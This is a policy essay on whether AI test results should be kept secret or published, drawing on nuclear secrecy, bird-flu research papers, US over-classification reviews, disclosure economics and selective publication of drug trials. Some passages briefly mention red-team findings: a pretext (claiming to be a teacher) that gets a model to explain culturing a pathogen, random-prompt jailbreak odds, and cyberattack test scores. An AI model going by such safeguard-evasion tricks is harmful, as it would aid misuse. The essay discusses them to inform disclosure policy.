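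In 1945, nearly everyone who knew how to make an atomic bomb worked for the Manhattan Project or had stolen the information from it. By 1979, outsiders could piece together much about the hydrogen bomb from public sources, as Howard Morland did for *The Progressive*. The magazine sent his article to the Energy Department to check the technical details. The department replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages so that the rest could be published. The editors refused, and the government sued.

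In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren saw "no plausible reason why the public needs to know the technical details" to debate nuclear policy. He suggested that five mediators with security clearances, including two weapons scientists and two people from the media, spend ten days trying to agree on what to delete. He warned that he would issue an injunction if either side refused, and he issued it the same day.

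Warren was probably right about the general debate, since a voter can have a sensible opinion on the arms race without knowing how a hydrogen bomb works. But the magazine also made the narrower claim that secrecy was giving the country a false sense of security, because a diligent outsider could find the secret. For that claim, the finding and the method were almost the same thing. Readers had to see the design to check whether Morland had really found it, and if the article left it out, they would have to take somebody's word that he had.

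An outside expert could have checked the claim for them, as supporters of the third position would suggest. Warren considered appointing a panel of experts to advise him on the danger, but decided it would only add to the opinions he already had. According to EBSCO, the experts in the case agreed that Morland's information was accurate but disagreed about how much harm it could do. Outside reviewers of AI tests could easily disagree in the same way.

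The judge also mentioned a famous example of working backwards from a published result. The physicist G. I. Taylor had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. For a very strong blast, the energy released is roughly

*E* ≈ *ρr*⁵/*t*²,

where *ρ* is the density of the air and *r* is the radius of the fireball at time *t*. A fireball with a radius of 140 metres after 0.025 seconds, in air with a density of 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, gives about 10¹⁴ joules, or the energy of 25,000 tons of TNT. An official might have thought that such a picture showed only that the bomb worked. Anyone with the right physics, a scale and the timing could also get the score.

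The lawsuit itself revealed that Morland was largely right. Warren wrote in his public findings, which any foreign weapons designer could read, that nobody had yet published a correct description of the American design and that the article would give other countries vital information. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, told Minnesota Public Radio (MPR, 1979) that the injunction made it hard to explain publicly what the case was about.

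About six months after the government sued to stop The Progressive from publishing Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter on the same subject by Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer. The Justice Department dropped the case the next day, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. The Progressive then printed the article unchanged and claimed that the attempt to suppress it had led to the disclosure of far more technical information than it contained. The magazine was not a neutral source, but the injunction clearly did not keep the subject secret for long.

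### Universities and the missing middle ground

One compromise is to publish the finding and share the method only with people who need it, but American policy on university research largely ruled this out.

In the early 1980s, officials worried that the Soviet Union was getting military technology from American universities. A National Academies panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, investigated. In *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the panel reported a strong consensus that universities and open science had caused very little of the problem.

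The panel still proposed a narrow grey area between open and classified research. It would cover a technology only if all four of these things were true:

1. It was developing rapidly, with a short time between basic science and use.
2. It had direct military uses, or it had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques.
3. Getting it would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
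4. Only the United States, or friendly countries with equally secure controls, had the information.

The National Academies panel thought that if such research did not justify classification, the government could ask to see certain manuscripts when the researchers sent them to a publisher. It would then have 60 days to request changes, but the university would keep the right to publish. The government could also bar citizens of certain countries from working directly on the project. The panel wanted agencies to record all such restrictions so that somebody could see how often agencies used them.

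President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), said that the results of federally funded fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that an agency wanting to control them for national security should classify them. Agencies had to consider whether to classify the results before awarding the money. They could restrict unclassified research only "as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes."

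That exception could be important. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that the directive contained a loophole. Some agencies also went back to restricting research that was not classified. FAS's *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research* describes a June 2008 Pentagon memo that told defence agencies to stop restricting unclassified fundamental research, after complaints that such restrictions had increased since the September 2001 attacks.

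The directive protects researchers from vague official pressure, because an agency has to either classify their work or let them publish it. But this leaves officials few good options when a conclusion is safe to publish and the details are not. A university team that tested an AI model with a federal grant could run into this problem if its work counted as fundamental research. The directive does not apply to a company that tests its own model with its own money.

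### Two experiments with bird flu

By February 2013, the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed 364 of the 615 people known to have caught it. Nearly all had been in close contact with infected poultry, and scientists did not know whether the virus could ever spread easily between people. Two groups with US government funding tried to find out, using ferrets as a substitute for humans. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* describes their work.

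Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin replaced part of the 2009 pandemic swine flu virus with a modified part of H5N1. The hybrid spread through the air between ferrets in separate cages but did not kill them, and existing vaccines and drugs worked against it. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam modified H5N1 itself and passed it repeatedly from sick ferrets to healthy ones until it could spread between cages. Five genetic changes were enough to let it spread this way.

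The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed Fouchier's and Kawaoka's papers in autumn 2011. The board wanted the conclusion published because it showed that a natural H5N1 pandemic could happen, but it thought the details would let others make the virus. On 30 November it asked the journal *Science* to cut the methods and the specific mutations from Fouchier's paper, according to Bionity's *U.S. National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommends Science to publish an abbreviated version*. It gave the same advice on Kawaoka's paper, which had been submitted to *Nature*. NIH's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* later called this advice unprecedented. The journals did not have to follow it, but they agreed to delay publication.

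Separating the conclusion from the details was easy. Fouchier had already described his work at a conference in September, and the board never asked anyone to hide the main result. But some of the people protecting the public needed the details. Scientists had already found each of Fouchier's five changes in natural H5N1 viruses, and a laboratory could watch for a strain that combined them only if it knew what they were.

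The board therefore urged the government to create a secure way of sharing the full papers with scientists who had a legitimate need for them. No such system was ready, and there were several obstacles to building one:

- Countries shared flu samples under an international agreement that promised them a share in the benefits of the research. They might stop sending samples if they could not see the results.
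- Research that the government reviews before publication for security reasons can lose its exemption from export controls. Foreign scientists might then need a licence to see it, even inside the United States.
- Fouchier worked in the Netherlands and *Nature* is a British journal, so an American system would not have covered everyone involved.

In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting recommended publishing both papers in full. The authors clarified their results there and then revised the papers. The American board, the NSABB, met again on 29 and 30 March and reversed its advice. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further scientific clarification.

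The majority no longer thought the papers would help anyone cause harm in the near future, because the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly deadly and able to spread through the air. They also thought the details could improve surveillance, and feared that withholding them would damage international cooperation. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's virus appeared to be as deadly as the original, and that his paper was therefore immediately useful for making a weapon. They also doubted that laboratories were equipped to use the list of mutations, and worried that it would distract laboratories from more important mutations.

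It is unclear how far the reversal shows that partial publication can't work, because the board changed its mind about the danger as well as the benefits, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the board did not say how much each reason counted. The board still said that information enabling someone to build a virus that was both deadly and airborne should stay out of Fouchier's paper, and that a secure way of sharing such details was essential. The editors of *Nature*, by contrast, said that in future they would not consider cutting key details or limiting access to selected readers.

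### What is different about an AI model

Even with the full method, repeating Fouchier's experiment takes a laboratory, ferrets and considerable skill. By contrast, someone who reads that a public AI model can help with a cyberattack can open an account and start asking, because the developer already sells access to the model, which is the hardest part of the method to reproduce.

Suppose one prompt in 200 gets a public model to help with a dangerous task. An attacker who tries prompts at random has about a 63% chance of finding a working one within 200 attempts, and about a 90% chance within 460. Keeping the testers' prompts secret might delay him by a few days. The delay could be longer if the developer noticed the attempts and closed his account, but the developer can do neither if he has downloaded the model to his own computer.

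Hiding the verdict on a released model usually gives little protection. The main exception is when ordinary users can't repeat the test. For example, a government that uses expensive tools to test a version without safeguards may find abilities that a customer would take a long time to discover.

Before a model is released, its score may be the only sign outsiders have of what it can do, much as the world had no proof before Hiroshima that an atomic bomb would work. A rival developer or foreign government that learns the score may spend more on building a similar model, or try to steal this one. Ordinary criminals can do neither, so they gain much less from the news. The public also needs the score more than it would if outsiders could test the model.

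Sharing the details with a few approved people is easier for some AI tests than it was for bird flu. If a model finds a flaw in software, the testers usually know which company can fix it. Details from biological weapons tests are harder to share this way, because the people who might need them, such as vaccine researchers and public health laboratories, are spread around the world.

### Which layers have come apart

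The table compares the atomic bomb and bird flu cases with the British AI Security Institute's cyber tests of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. "Working details" are what someone would need to repeat the dangerous result, such as the prompts and transcripts of a successful attack.

| Layer | Atomic bomb, 1945 | Bird flu, 2011–12 | British tests of Mythos, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Public | Public | Public |
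| Numbers | Size of the stockpile kept secret | Full data held back, then published | Success rates public |
| Outline of the method | Public, except how to construct the bomb | Held back, then published | Public |
| Working details | Secret | Held back, then published | Secret |

Officials separated the finding from the method in all three cases. Nobody could rebuild Fouchier's virus knowing only that it spread between ferrets, or copy Mythos's attack on a simulated company network knowing only that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Developers have also published scores on biology tests without the questions. An agency that wants to keep a finding secret therefore can't rely on the claim that publishing it would reveal the method. It would have to argue that the finding itself is dangerous, as the news of the atomic bomb was.

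Scores can usually also be published without revealing methods, unless they are specific enough to point attackers to the weakest target. The public can learn nearly as much about the model from a combined score for 20 brands of firewall as from a score for each brand, while attackers learn much less. An outline of the method reveals more than a score but less than full instructions. The British institute, for example, could describe a 32-step attack without saying how to carry out each step.

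Findings are hardest to separate from methods in tests of safeguards. If testers report that a model explains how to culture a pathogen to anyone who claims to be a teacher, they reveal the trick that gets past the safeguard. They could instead report that one of the 50 tricks they tried worked, and tell only the developer which one. Once the developer has blocked that trick, the testers can usually publish the rest.

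## How often officials keep too much secret

Testers can publish most findings without giving away their methods, but officials may still choose to keep those findings secret. Leaving the decision to officials does little harm if they usually withhold only what is dangerous. But if they habitually withhold much more, the public has good reason to want publication by default or an outside check.

Government testing of AI models is too new to have much of a track record, so the best evidence is about U.S. government secrecy in general. Seven official bodies examined that secrecy between 1956 and 2020. They mostly agreed that officials classify too much, but nobody has produced a reliable figure for how much.

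### Four early reviews

In August 1956, Defense Secretary Charles Wilson asked a small committee how to stop leaks from the Pentagon. Its chairman was Charles Coolidge, a former assistant secretary of defense, and the other four members were retired senior officers. They had three months and consulted about fifty people.

The Coolidge Committee (1956) concluded that too much was leaking, but also that over-classification had reached "serious proportions". For example, the Pentagon had tried to keep the appearance of new aircraft secret even when the manufacturer had to roll the test model out beside a public highway. The committee thought over-classification contributed to the leaks, because people who saw secrecy stamps on trivial papers became careless with all stamped papers.

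The committee was less worried about what over-classification kept from the public. It had heard that officials classified information to hide their mistakes, but it found no examples, and it thought most of the over-classified material wasn't important for the public to know.

Congress had already ordered a wider review under Loyd Wright, a former president of the American Bar Association. The Wright Commission worked for eighteen months without holding a public hearing or making a public statement, according to the Moynihan Commission's *Major Reviews of the U.S. Secrecy System*. In June 1957 it warned that over-classification endangered national security. It recommended abolishing the Confidential level, letting only agency heads make the initial decision to classify information, and making it a crime for anyone, including journalists, to disclose classified information without permission.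 The Confidential level still exists, and agency heads can still delegate their power to classify.

The early review most relevant to AI is the one led by the physicist Frederick Seitz, because it mainly covered scientific and technical information. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, set up his task force in late 1969. The members were scientists and engineers, including Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb. They consulted weapons scientists and senior officers, and looked at how classification worked in a few cases.

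Seitz's task force guessed that tightly controlled information would stay secret for perhaps five years on average. It advised the Pentagon to count on no more than one year of secrecy for vital information, because others would discover the same thing, steal it or learn it some other way. If secrets last five years on average and become known at a steady rate, about 18% are known after one year and 86% after ten.

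The Defense Science Board (1970) supported these estimates with examples rather than a count of lost secrets. It said that Britain and China had developed hydrogen bombs without much delay despite elaborate American and Soviet secrecy, and that the American lead in microwave electronics and computing had grown after the government decided in 1946 to release its wartime research. These examples are good, but they may exaggerate how often secrecy fails, because successful secrets are harder to list. The Moynihan Commission noted that most recent examples of successful wartime secrecy were still classified.

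The task force also thought the Pentagon could reduce the amount of classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90%. Part of the reduction would come from ending secrecy sooner, so the 90% would include some information that officials had been right to classify at first. For example, a missile design that deserved two years of protection would count if the Pentagon was still keeping it secret in the sixth year.

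The last of the four early reviews began in the 1980s, when Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger asked a commission led by Richard Stilwell, a retired general, to look for weaknesses in the Pentagon's security. The commission reported in 1985 that decisions to classify received "little scrutiny", but it mainly blamed officials for not following the existing policy. It recommended, among other things, further reducing the number of people who could make the original decision to classify information. This part of the system did improve, and by 1997 that number was lower than ever before.

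### The Moynihan Commission and secrecy as regulation

In 1994, Congress created the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democratic senator and former vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, chaired it. Its twelve members included a former director of central intelligence, a former head of the agency that runs America's spy satellites, and Jesse Helms, a conservative Republican senator. Their report of March 1997 was unanimous, which is more impressive because these members had no obvious dislike of secrecy.

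The commission's main idea was that secrecy is a form of government regulation that controls what people may know rather than what they may do. A factory owner who dislikes a pollution rule can read it, work out what it costs him and complain to his senator. With secrecy, according to the commission's *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* (1997), "the public cannot know the extent or the content of the regulation." The people harmed by it therefore can't push back, and officials hear mainly from colleagues who want more secrecy.

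Staff of the Moynihan Commission questioned officials about their classification decisions and read classified documents, including about 100 at the National Security Agency on one visit. The Commission's *Rethinking Classification* describes some of what they found. One intelligence agency had classified a memo about a "family day" for employees' relatives because the person who signed it was working under cover. Without the name, the memo would have been unclassified. When the staff asked why certain briefing slides were secret, one answer was "This is just the way we prepare our materials."

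The few officials with original classification authority made only a small share of these decisions. In the six years before the report, 94% of classification decisions were "derivative", meaning that someone copied or paraphrased classified material or followed a classification guide, a set of instructions on what to treat as secret. About three million people in government and industry could make derivative decisions, and most had little or no formal training.

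The staff also found that nearly every NSA intelligence report they read carried a marking that the president had abolished more than a year earlier. The agency was waiting to update its computer programs because it expected further changes and wanted to make them all at once.

The commission thought that only a law could change this, because presidents kept replacing one another's orders and some officials simply waited for the next one. Its proposed statute would have set these rules:

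- Officials could classify information only if they could show a need to protect it, and not if there was significant doubt.
- The standards for classification would weigh the benefit of disclosure against the need for secrecy.
- Secrecy would end after ten years unless the agency certified that the information still needed protection, and after thirty years unless release would demonstrably harm a person or the government's current work.
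- Agencies would publish their procedures for public comment and report to Congress every year.

The second rule, later called the balancing test, was the biggest change. Under the order then in force, officials could classify information if disclosing it could damage national security, and they didn't have to consider what the public would gain. Suppose publishing a test verdict would slightly help a foreign intelligence service but would prompt a thousand hospitals to strengthen their networks. Under that order, an official could classify the verdict without considering the hospitals, which the balancing test would require him to do.

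### What Congress did with the proposal

Moynihan, Helms and two other members of the commission introduced a bill in May 1997. According to the S&G Bulletin, a Federation of American Scientists newsletter on secrecy, the original version largely repeated President Clinton's existing order. The version in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Government Secrecy Act of 1997* (1998), which the committee approved unanimously in July 1998, went further. It required officials to apply the balancing test and let judges in FOIA cases check whether they had done so properly. It also created an appeals board made up entirely of people from outside government.

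The White House objected in a letter that September. Berger (1998), Clinton's national security adviser, wrote that the balancing test "must be eliminated" because it could encourage judges to intrude on the president's constitutional authority. He also said that more than half of original classification decisions properly lasted longer than ten years, so the proposed limit would need "a huge new bureaucracy". Requiring written reasons for every decision, he argued, would add paperwork without necessarily improving the decisions.

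Three public-interest organisations replied that no federal court would ever release national security information over the president's objection. They still thought the possibility of court review was useful because it made agencies obey the law. They gave the example of the CIA, which released the total intelligence budget in 1997 only after it had to defend the secrecy in court.

Representative Lee Hamilton, a member of the commission, thought accepting the White House's changes would gut the bill. He wrote in October that reform was dead in that Congress without the administration's support. Moynihan (1998), in *Government Secrecy Reform Act*, was more hopeful and told the Senate that the two sides were close to agreement, but the Intelligence Committee had not taken up the bill. He reintroduced it in January 1999 with the Senate leaders of both parties as co-sponsors, and it failed again.

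Moynihan then backed a weaker bill, the Public Interest Declassification Act. Steven Aftergood, who directed the Federation of American Scientists' secrecy project, called it "woefully misconceived", partly because it had no enforcement provisions, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (1999). In 2000, Congress passed a version that created an advisory board, the Public Interest Declassification Board.

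About twenty years after the commission's report, a witness who had also testified to the commission told Congress that most of the report's recommendations had never been carried out, according to Unredacted, a blog on government secrecy. One exception was a national declassification centre, which President Obama established in 2009.

In his letter, Berger mostly objected to the bill's remedy, especially to giving judges and outsiders more power. He did not claim that officials were classifying about the right amount, so the bill's failure is not much evidence that the commission was wrong about over-classification.

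### The 9/11 Commission and the declassification board

The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 was more concerned about what officials hid from one another. It interviewed more than 1,200 people and had access to intelligence files. In its 2004 report, the commission warned that security rules encouraged over-classification and discouraged agencies from sharing information. Congress later adopted the commission's proposal to publish the total intelligence budget each year, and cited its warning in the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010.

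The Public Interest Declassification Board can advise the president but can't order an agency to release anything. For its 2012 report, *Transforming Classification*, it heard from officials who classify and declassify documents, and from historians and transparency groups. It concluded that current practices were outdated and "keep too much information from the public" (beSpacific, *Transforming Classification 2012 Report to the President*, 2012), and it blamed an "outdated secrecy bias". Agencies were also producing so many electronic records that reviewing files page by page before release had become unworkable, and the board wanted software to do more of the reviewing.

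In a 2020 report, the board again called for modern technology and stronger central leadership. Neither report led to a new classification system.

### Estimates from 1% to 99%

Estimates of over-classification differ widely. For more than a decade before 1997, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) estimated that between 1% and 10% of classified documents were classified unnecessarily. In 1995 the Pentagon's inspector general called the department's classification process "fundamentally sound". But Rodney McDaniel, a former executive secretary of the National Security Council, estimated that only 10% of classification legitimately protected secrets. In 1985, staff of two House subcommittees proposed a system under which about 90% of classified information would no longer qualify for classification.

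Officials and former officials have given similarly varied estimates in testimony to Congress, based on professional judgement rather than audits. William Florence, a retired Air Force security expert, said in 1971 that at least 99.5% of classified documents could be disclosed without harming the nation's defence. In 2004, Carol Haave, the Pentagon official responsible for counterintelligence and security, estimated that about half of classified information was over-classified.

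Some of the disagreement is about what to count. Suppose an agency has 100 classified documents of ten pages each. Five contain nothing sensitive, and each of the other 95 has one sensitive page. The agency has over-classified 5% of its documents but needlessly withheld 905 of its 1,000 pages, or about 90%, so ISOO and the critics could both be right about such an agency.

Audits are better evidence because auditors read the documents. The 2010 Act required inspectors general to evaluate their agencies' classification practices by September 2013 and again by September 2016. They had to assess whether agencies were following the rules and what was causing mistakes, but they did not have to estimate a government-wide rate of over-classification. An inspector who applies a loose standard will also approve the classification of documents that a stricter standard would release.

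ISOO's statistics don't establish how often officials keep too much secret either. Its figure of more than 3.5 million classification decisions for 1995 was a rough extrapolation from samples, and one decision could cover a single page or hundreds. Several agencies admitted doing little to check the numbers they supplied. ISOO did not inspect any agency's classified documents on site between 1994 and late 1996.

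The evidence that over-classification is common is much stronger than the evidence for a rate of 50% or 90%, and neither figure should be quoted as a measurement. Pentagon-appointed reviewers repeatedly found over-classification, and so did a commission that included former intelligence chiefs.

### Why officials play safe

The Coolidge Committee said officials had a reason to "play safe" because their superiors might criticise them severely for releasing something sensitive but rarely criticised them for protecting too much. Later reviewers kept giving much the same explanation. In 1958, for example, a House subcommittee under John Moss blamed the Pentagon for punishing under-classification but not over-classification.

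A sensible official can decide to keep a test result secret even when the public would be better off if he published it. Suppose publishing the result has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of damage, but would otherwise save hospitals $50,000. The expected damage is only $10,000, so publishing is better for the public. But if the damage occurred, the official might lose a promotion worth $20,000 to him, and nobody would reward him for the losses the hospitals avoided. His own expected cost is therefore $200 if he publishes and almost nothing if he doesn't.

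The Coolidge Committee recommended a much harsher response to leaks than to over-classification. It wanted prompt investigations of leaks, "stern disciplinary action" and grand jury questioning of journalists in the worst cases, while senior officials who received an over-classified document were to send it back "with displeasure". President Obama's 2009 order set penalties for knowing or negligent over-classification, but they are hard to impose on an official who can say he was being careful.

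Harsher penalties for leaks would probably lead officials to keep even more secret. In 2000, President Clinton vetoed a bill that would have broadened the secrecy laws, warning that fear of prosecution might discourage officials even from appropriate public discussion (PBS, 2000).

Officials also keep too much secret for reasons other than fear. Classifying a document takes a moment, while declassifying it can mean consulting the office that produced it and notifying everyone who has a copy. Secrecy also gives officials power over colleagues who don't have the information. Some decisions are silly. According to Time's *The U.S. Mania for Classification*, the Navy classified a report about shark attacks that had happened in 1916.

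### How much caution is reasonable

Defenders of the officials can reply that avoiding disasters requires some over-classification, since nobody can take back a secret once it is released. Suppose releasing a dangerous result does 20 times as much harm as withholding a harmless one. An official who wants to do the least harm should withhold any result with more than about a 5% chance of being dangerous. If he withholds 100 results that each have a 10% chance, he is right every time, even though about 90 of them will turn out to be harmless. Finding later that most withheld results were harmless therefore doesn't prove that officials used bad judgement.

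This is a good argument for caution about transcripts and unpatched vulnerabilities, but it doesn't justify most of the secrecy the reviewers found. Removing one name would have made the family-day memo safe, so nobody had to guess whether it was dangerous. The argument also treats each decision separately, but if staff respect the secrecy stamp less each time they see it on something trivial, over-classification makes the real secrets less safe. The Coolidge, Seitz and Moynihan reviewers all thought the government could protect important secrets better if it kept fewer secrets overall.

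### Which lessons apply to AI results

There are far fewer AI test results than classified documents: CAISI's evaluations numbered in the dozens, while the government made millions of classification decisions a year in the 1990s. Berger's complaint about paperwork has little force here, because a senior official could write a page explaining each decision to withhold a verdict, and a reviewer could read them all in a week. The volume of material explains much of the delay in releasing old government files, but it is a poor excuse for keeping an AI verdict secret.

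The same incentives apply to AI test results. An NSA official can expect trouble for publishing a score that later helps an attacker, but probably not for withholding a useful warning. Derivative classification could make this worse. If a classification guide said that all results of the new cyber tests were secret, staff would classify every result without considering whether it was dangerous. That sentence in the guide could matter more than any later decision about a particular model, so it would be the best place to require a detailed justification. Even Berger, who opposed requiring written reasons for every decision, agreed that they made sense for decisions included in a classification guide.

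Seitz's estimates probably overstate how long AI findings are worth keeping secret. A month after its first report on Mythos Preview, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched that model's score on the simulated company network. Keeping the first result secret for a year would have hidden what Mythos could do long after another company's model could do it too. This reasoning applies much less to a biological protocol, which doesn't become safer when a new model comes out.

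The Defense Science Board also made an exception for major weaknesses in military systems. It wanted to keep them secret, particularly until they were fixed, but warned that the secrecy must not stop people from recognising or repairing them. This exception fits unpatched software flaws well.

The reviews contain much less about private developers. None of the seven bodies studied how companies decide what to say about their own products, and ISOO does not inspect system cards. Officials usually over-classify because they fear blame or because it is easier, and they rarely make money from it. A company that withholds a bad result may protect its sales or share price, so it could have a stronger reason than any official to keep too much secret. Companies also have a reason to publish results that make their models look impressive or safe.

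## What happens when the holder chooses which results to release

A company or agency that decides which results to publish can release the ones that suit it and withhold the rest. This can mislead people more than publishing nothing, because someone who has seen three good results may think she knows how safe the model is, which she wouldn't think if she had seen none.

Economists have studied the same problem in companies that sell products or shares. They found that whether buyers can protect themselves often depends on whether they know that a result exists.

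### When silence gives a bad result away

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why a seller may be unable to hide a bad result. Imagine that five developers have each had a model tested for safety, and everyone knows the tests took place. The scores are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 out of 100, but customers don't know which developer got which.

In a simple example, five developers have test scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, where higher is better. If none of them publishes, customers assume that each model is average and rate it at 50. The developers with 70 and 90 do better by publishing. The remaining three average 30, so the developer with 50 publishes too. The last two average 20, so the developer with 30 also publishes. Customers then know that the one silent developer scored 10.

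Economists call this "unravelling". Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, points out that it works only if published results are true, perhaps because an auditor checks them. It also depends on everyone knowing that each developer has a result. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argued that managers often keep quiet about information that would change their company's share price because outsiders can't tell whether the managers have any. A manager with bad news can then pass for one with no news. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* lists several later models built on this idea.

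A simple version of Dye's model shows how much difference the doubt makes. Let scores be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and let *p* be the chance that a developer has a result at all. Customers rate every silent developer at some score *t*, so a developer publishes only if its own score is higher. Customers are right on average when

*t* = 100 × √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*)).

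If half of developers have a result, *t* is about 41. A developer with a score of 15 then stays silent, and customers treat its model as if it had scored 41. If 90% of developers have a result, *t* falls to 24, and at 99% it falls to 9. It reaches zero only when every developer is certain to have a result.

The economist Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that holders of information can also stay silent when publishing it is costly. For a dangerous-capability result, the drawback could be that it helps an attacker. So outsiders can't tell whether a silent holder has run no test, is protecting the public, or is hiding something embarrassing.

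### Three good results out of ten

Selective disclosure does more damage when the holder has many results, because even a dangerous model will usually pass some of the tests. Suppose a safe model passes each of several independent safety tests 90% of the time, and a dangerous model passes each 30% of the time. A reader initially thinks a new model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The holder runs ten tests, the model passes three, and the holder publishes only those three results.

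| What the reader knows | Chance that the model is safe |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| Three passes, which she thinks were the only tests | 96% |
| Three passes, which the tester would have picked out of ten however the others went | 62% |
| Three passes and seven failures | About 1 in 30,000 |

The model is almost certainly dangerous. All three published results are true, but a reader who trusts them becomes much more confident in the model.

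Suppose a tester runs ten tests and publishes only three passes. If a public register had listed all ten tests before they were run, readers would also see seven blanks. If embarrassment were the only reason to withhold a result, readers could treat those blanks as failures, because a tester with more passes would have published them. A tester with eight passes would therefore publish all eight, and withholding bad results would no longer hide them, as in Grossman and Milgrom's unraveling argument.

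Security makes it harder to infer why a result is missing, because the result might also have been too dangerous to publish. An agency that needs to hide a failure therefore has to withhold the passes too, preferably by naming in advance a whole category of tests whose results it won't publish. The public then learns nothing about the danger those tests measure, so the agency needs a good reason to withhold them.

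### The missing antidepressant trials

In 1979, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal called the selective publication of scientific results the "file drawer problem" (Sparks 2009, *Prying Open the File Drawer*). In his worst case, none of the treatments being tested work, and journals publish only the 5% of studies that come out positive by chance.

Rosenthal later helped to measure the problem in medicine. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, obtained the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients. They then searched the medical literature for articles on the same trials. Drug Store News' *NEJM report finds negative FDA reviews of antidepressants did not get published* gives the counts:

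| The FDA's view of the trial | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have found 48 apparently positive trials out of 51, or 94%. The FDA judged only 38 of the 74 trials positive, or 51%. The unpublished trials had 3,449 participants, so a substantial amount of evidence was missing.

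The 11 negative or questionable trials that were published as positive matter as much as the 22 that were never published. A rule requiring every trial to be published would not have exposed the 11. Turner and colleagues could identify them only because they could compare each article with the FDA's own account of the trial.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether drug companies had failed to submit articles or journals had rejected them, so the study does not establish that the companies hid the results on purpose. The doctor would have been misled either way. AI developers can publish any result on their own websites without going through a journal, so a gap in what they publish is more clearly their own choice.

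### The caveats missing from the Iraq paper

A holder can also choose which parts of a single document to release. On 1 October 2002, American intelligence agencies completed a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Three days later, the CIA published an unclassified paper on the same subject, about a week before Congress voted to authorise war.

The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two documents in a July 2004 report. The classified estimate introduced many of its conclusions with "we judge" or "we assess". The public paper dropped these phrases, which made opinions read like facts. It also left out the estimate's caveat that analysts had little specific information about Iraq's stock of chemical weapons, but still gave a figure for the stock's size. It omitted the Air Force intelligence chief's disagreement with the view that Iraq was building small unmanned aircraft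 mainly to deliver chemical and biological weapons. The committee concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public.

One of these omissions had a possible security reason, because Iraq could have benefited from learning how little the United States knew about Iraqi chemical weapons. But if the agencies had wanted to hide how little they knew, they could have left out the figure as well. Deleting "we judge" protected no source or method.

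Publishing the whole estimate would have shown readers that the agencies disagreed and that some of the evidence was thin. It still would not have given the public an accurate picture, since the committee found that most of the estimate's main conclusions were overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence.

An AI tester could also mislead readers with a true sentence by leaving out the test conditions. For example, "The model could not break into the network" sounds reassuring if readers don't know that the model had one attempt and no hacking tools.

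### Which assessments CAISI published

The American government's AI testing centre published five model assessments before June 2026. It released the first two as the US AI Safety Institute, its name until June 2025.

| Published | Model | Developer's country | Some of the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2024 | Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | United States | Solved 32.5% of 40 hacking challenges; most of the public jailbreaks tried got past its safeguards |
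| 18 December 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | United States | Solved 45% of the same number of challenges; roughly level with other models in biology |
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | China | Behind the best American models on almost every test, and much easier to misuse |
| 12 December 2025 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking | China | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind the leading American ones |
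| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek's V4 Pro | China | About eight months behind the leading American models |

These are the assessments on the website of NIST, CAISI's parent body. The list may be incomplete because NIST keeps no full register. Its CAISI news page, for example, leaves out NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*.

CAISI said on 5 May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Its five published reports cover seven models, so it published at most about one evaluation in six, if it counts each model separately. But CAISI gave the figure while describing its agreements with developers. If the figure covers only tests under those agreements, the Chinese models don't count, and the published share is at most two in 40.

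Every assessment published after December 2024 was of a Chinese model, although American models were often included for comparison. When the Commerce Department released the first of these reports, Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear that "American AI dominates". Someone who read only the 2025 and 2026 reports would learn much more about the faults of Chinese models than of American ones.

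Yet selective release can have innocent explanations. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the president's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models. CAISI can also download many Chinese models without asking anyone, but it gets unreleased American models through agreements with their developers, who may insist on confidentiality.

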